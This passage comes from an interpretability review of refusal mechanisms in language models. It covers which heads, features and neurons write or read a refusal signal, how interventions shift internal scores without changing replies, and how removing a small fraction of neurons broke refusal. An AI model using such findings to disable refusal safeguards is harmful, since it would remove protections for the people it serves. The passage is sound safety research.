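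Many components can write to the same feature or direction, so a model with a single refusal direction, or a few refusal features, may still have many components that write to them. Features can also be redundant, since the refusal features that Yeo and colleagues studied stayed partly active after the harm features were reversed.

### Internal scores and written refusals

Frank's internal measures could detect a change of 1 percent, but a reply usually changes only when the refusal signal falls far enough to make another opening more likely. A component can therefore have a statistically clear effect on the signal without changing any reply. Gemma's gate closed more than 8 percent of the internal gap, but even the broader intervention on Gemma's heads changed only one reply in 30.

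Researchers who count only refusal phrases can make the reverse error, as the gibberish from Qwen2.5 1.5B showed. A safety classifier avoids this error but can miss an intervention that turns a refusal into an evasive answer.

### Where the reading side is concentrated

Most of this evidence concerns writing. Siu and colleagues' sets end before the layers that turn the direction into words. Frank's experiments cover some of the reading, because the amplifiers respond to what the gate wrote, but he checked only three to six later heads in each model.

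The clearest evidence that reading is concentrated comes from Cheng and colleagues, who recovered most of a steering vector's effect through about a tenth of the connections between components. SafeSeek's comparison also suggests concentration, since removing a small fraction of neurons broke refusal more completely than removing a much larger fraction of heads. However, its switches cover the whole network, so some of those neurons may help write the signal instead of reading it. Weng and colleagues' reset experiments in Gemma 4 12B suggest instead that many MLP layers help convert the signal into words.
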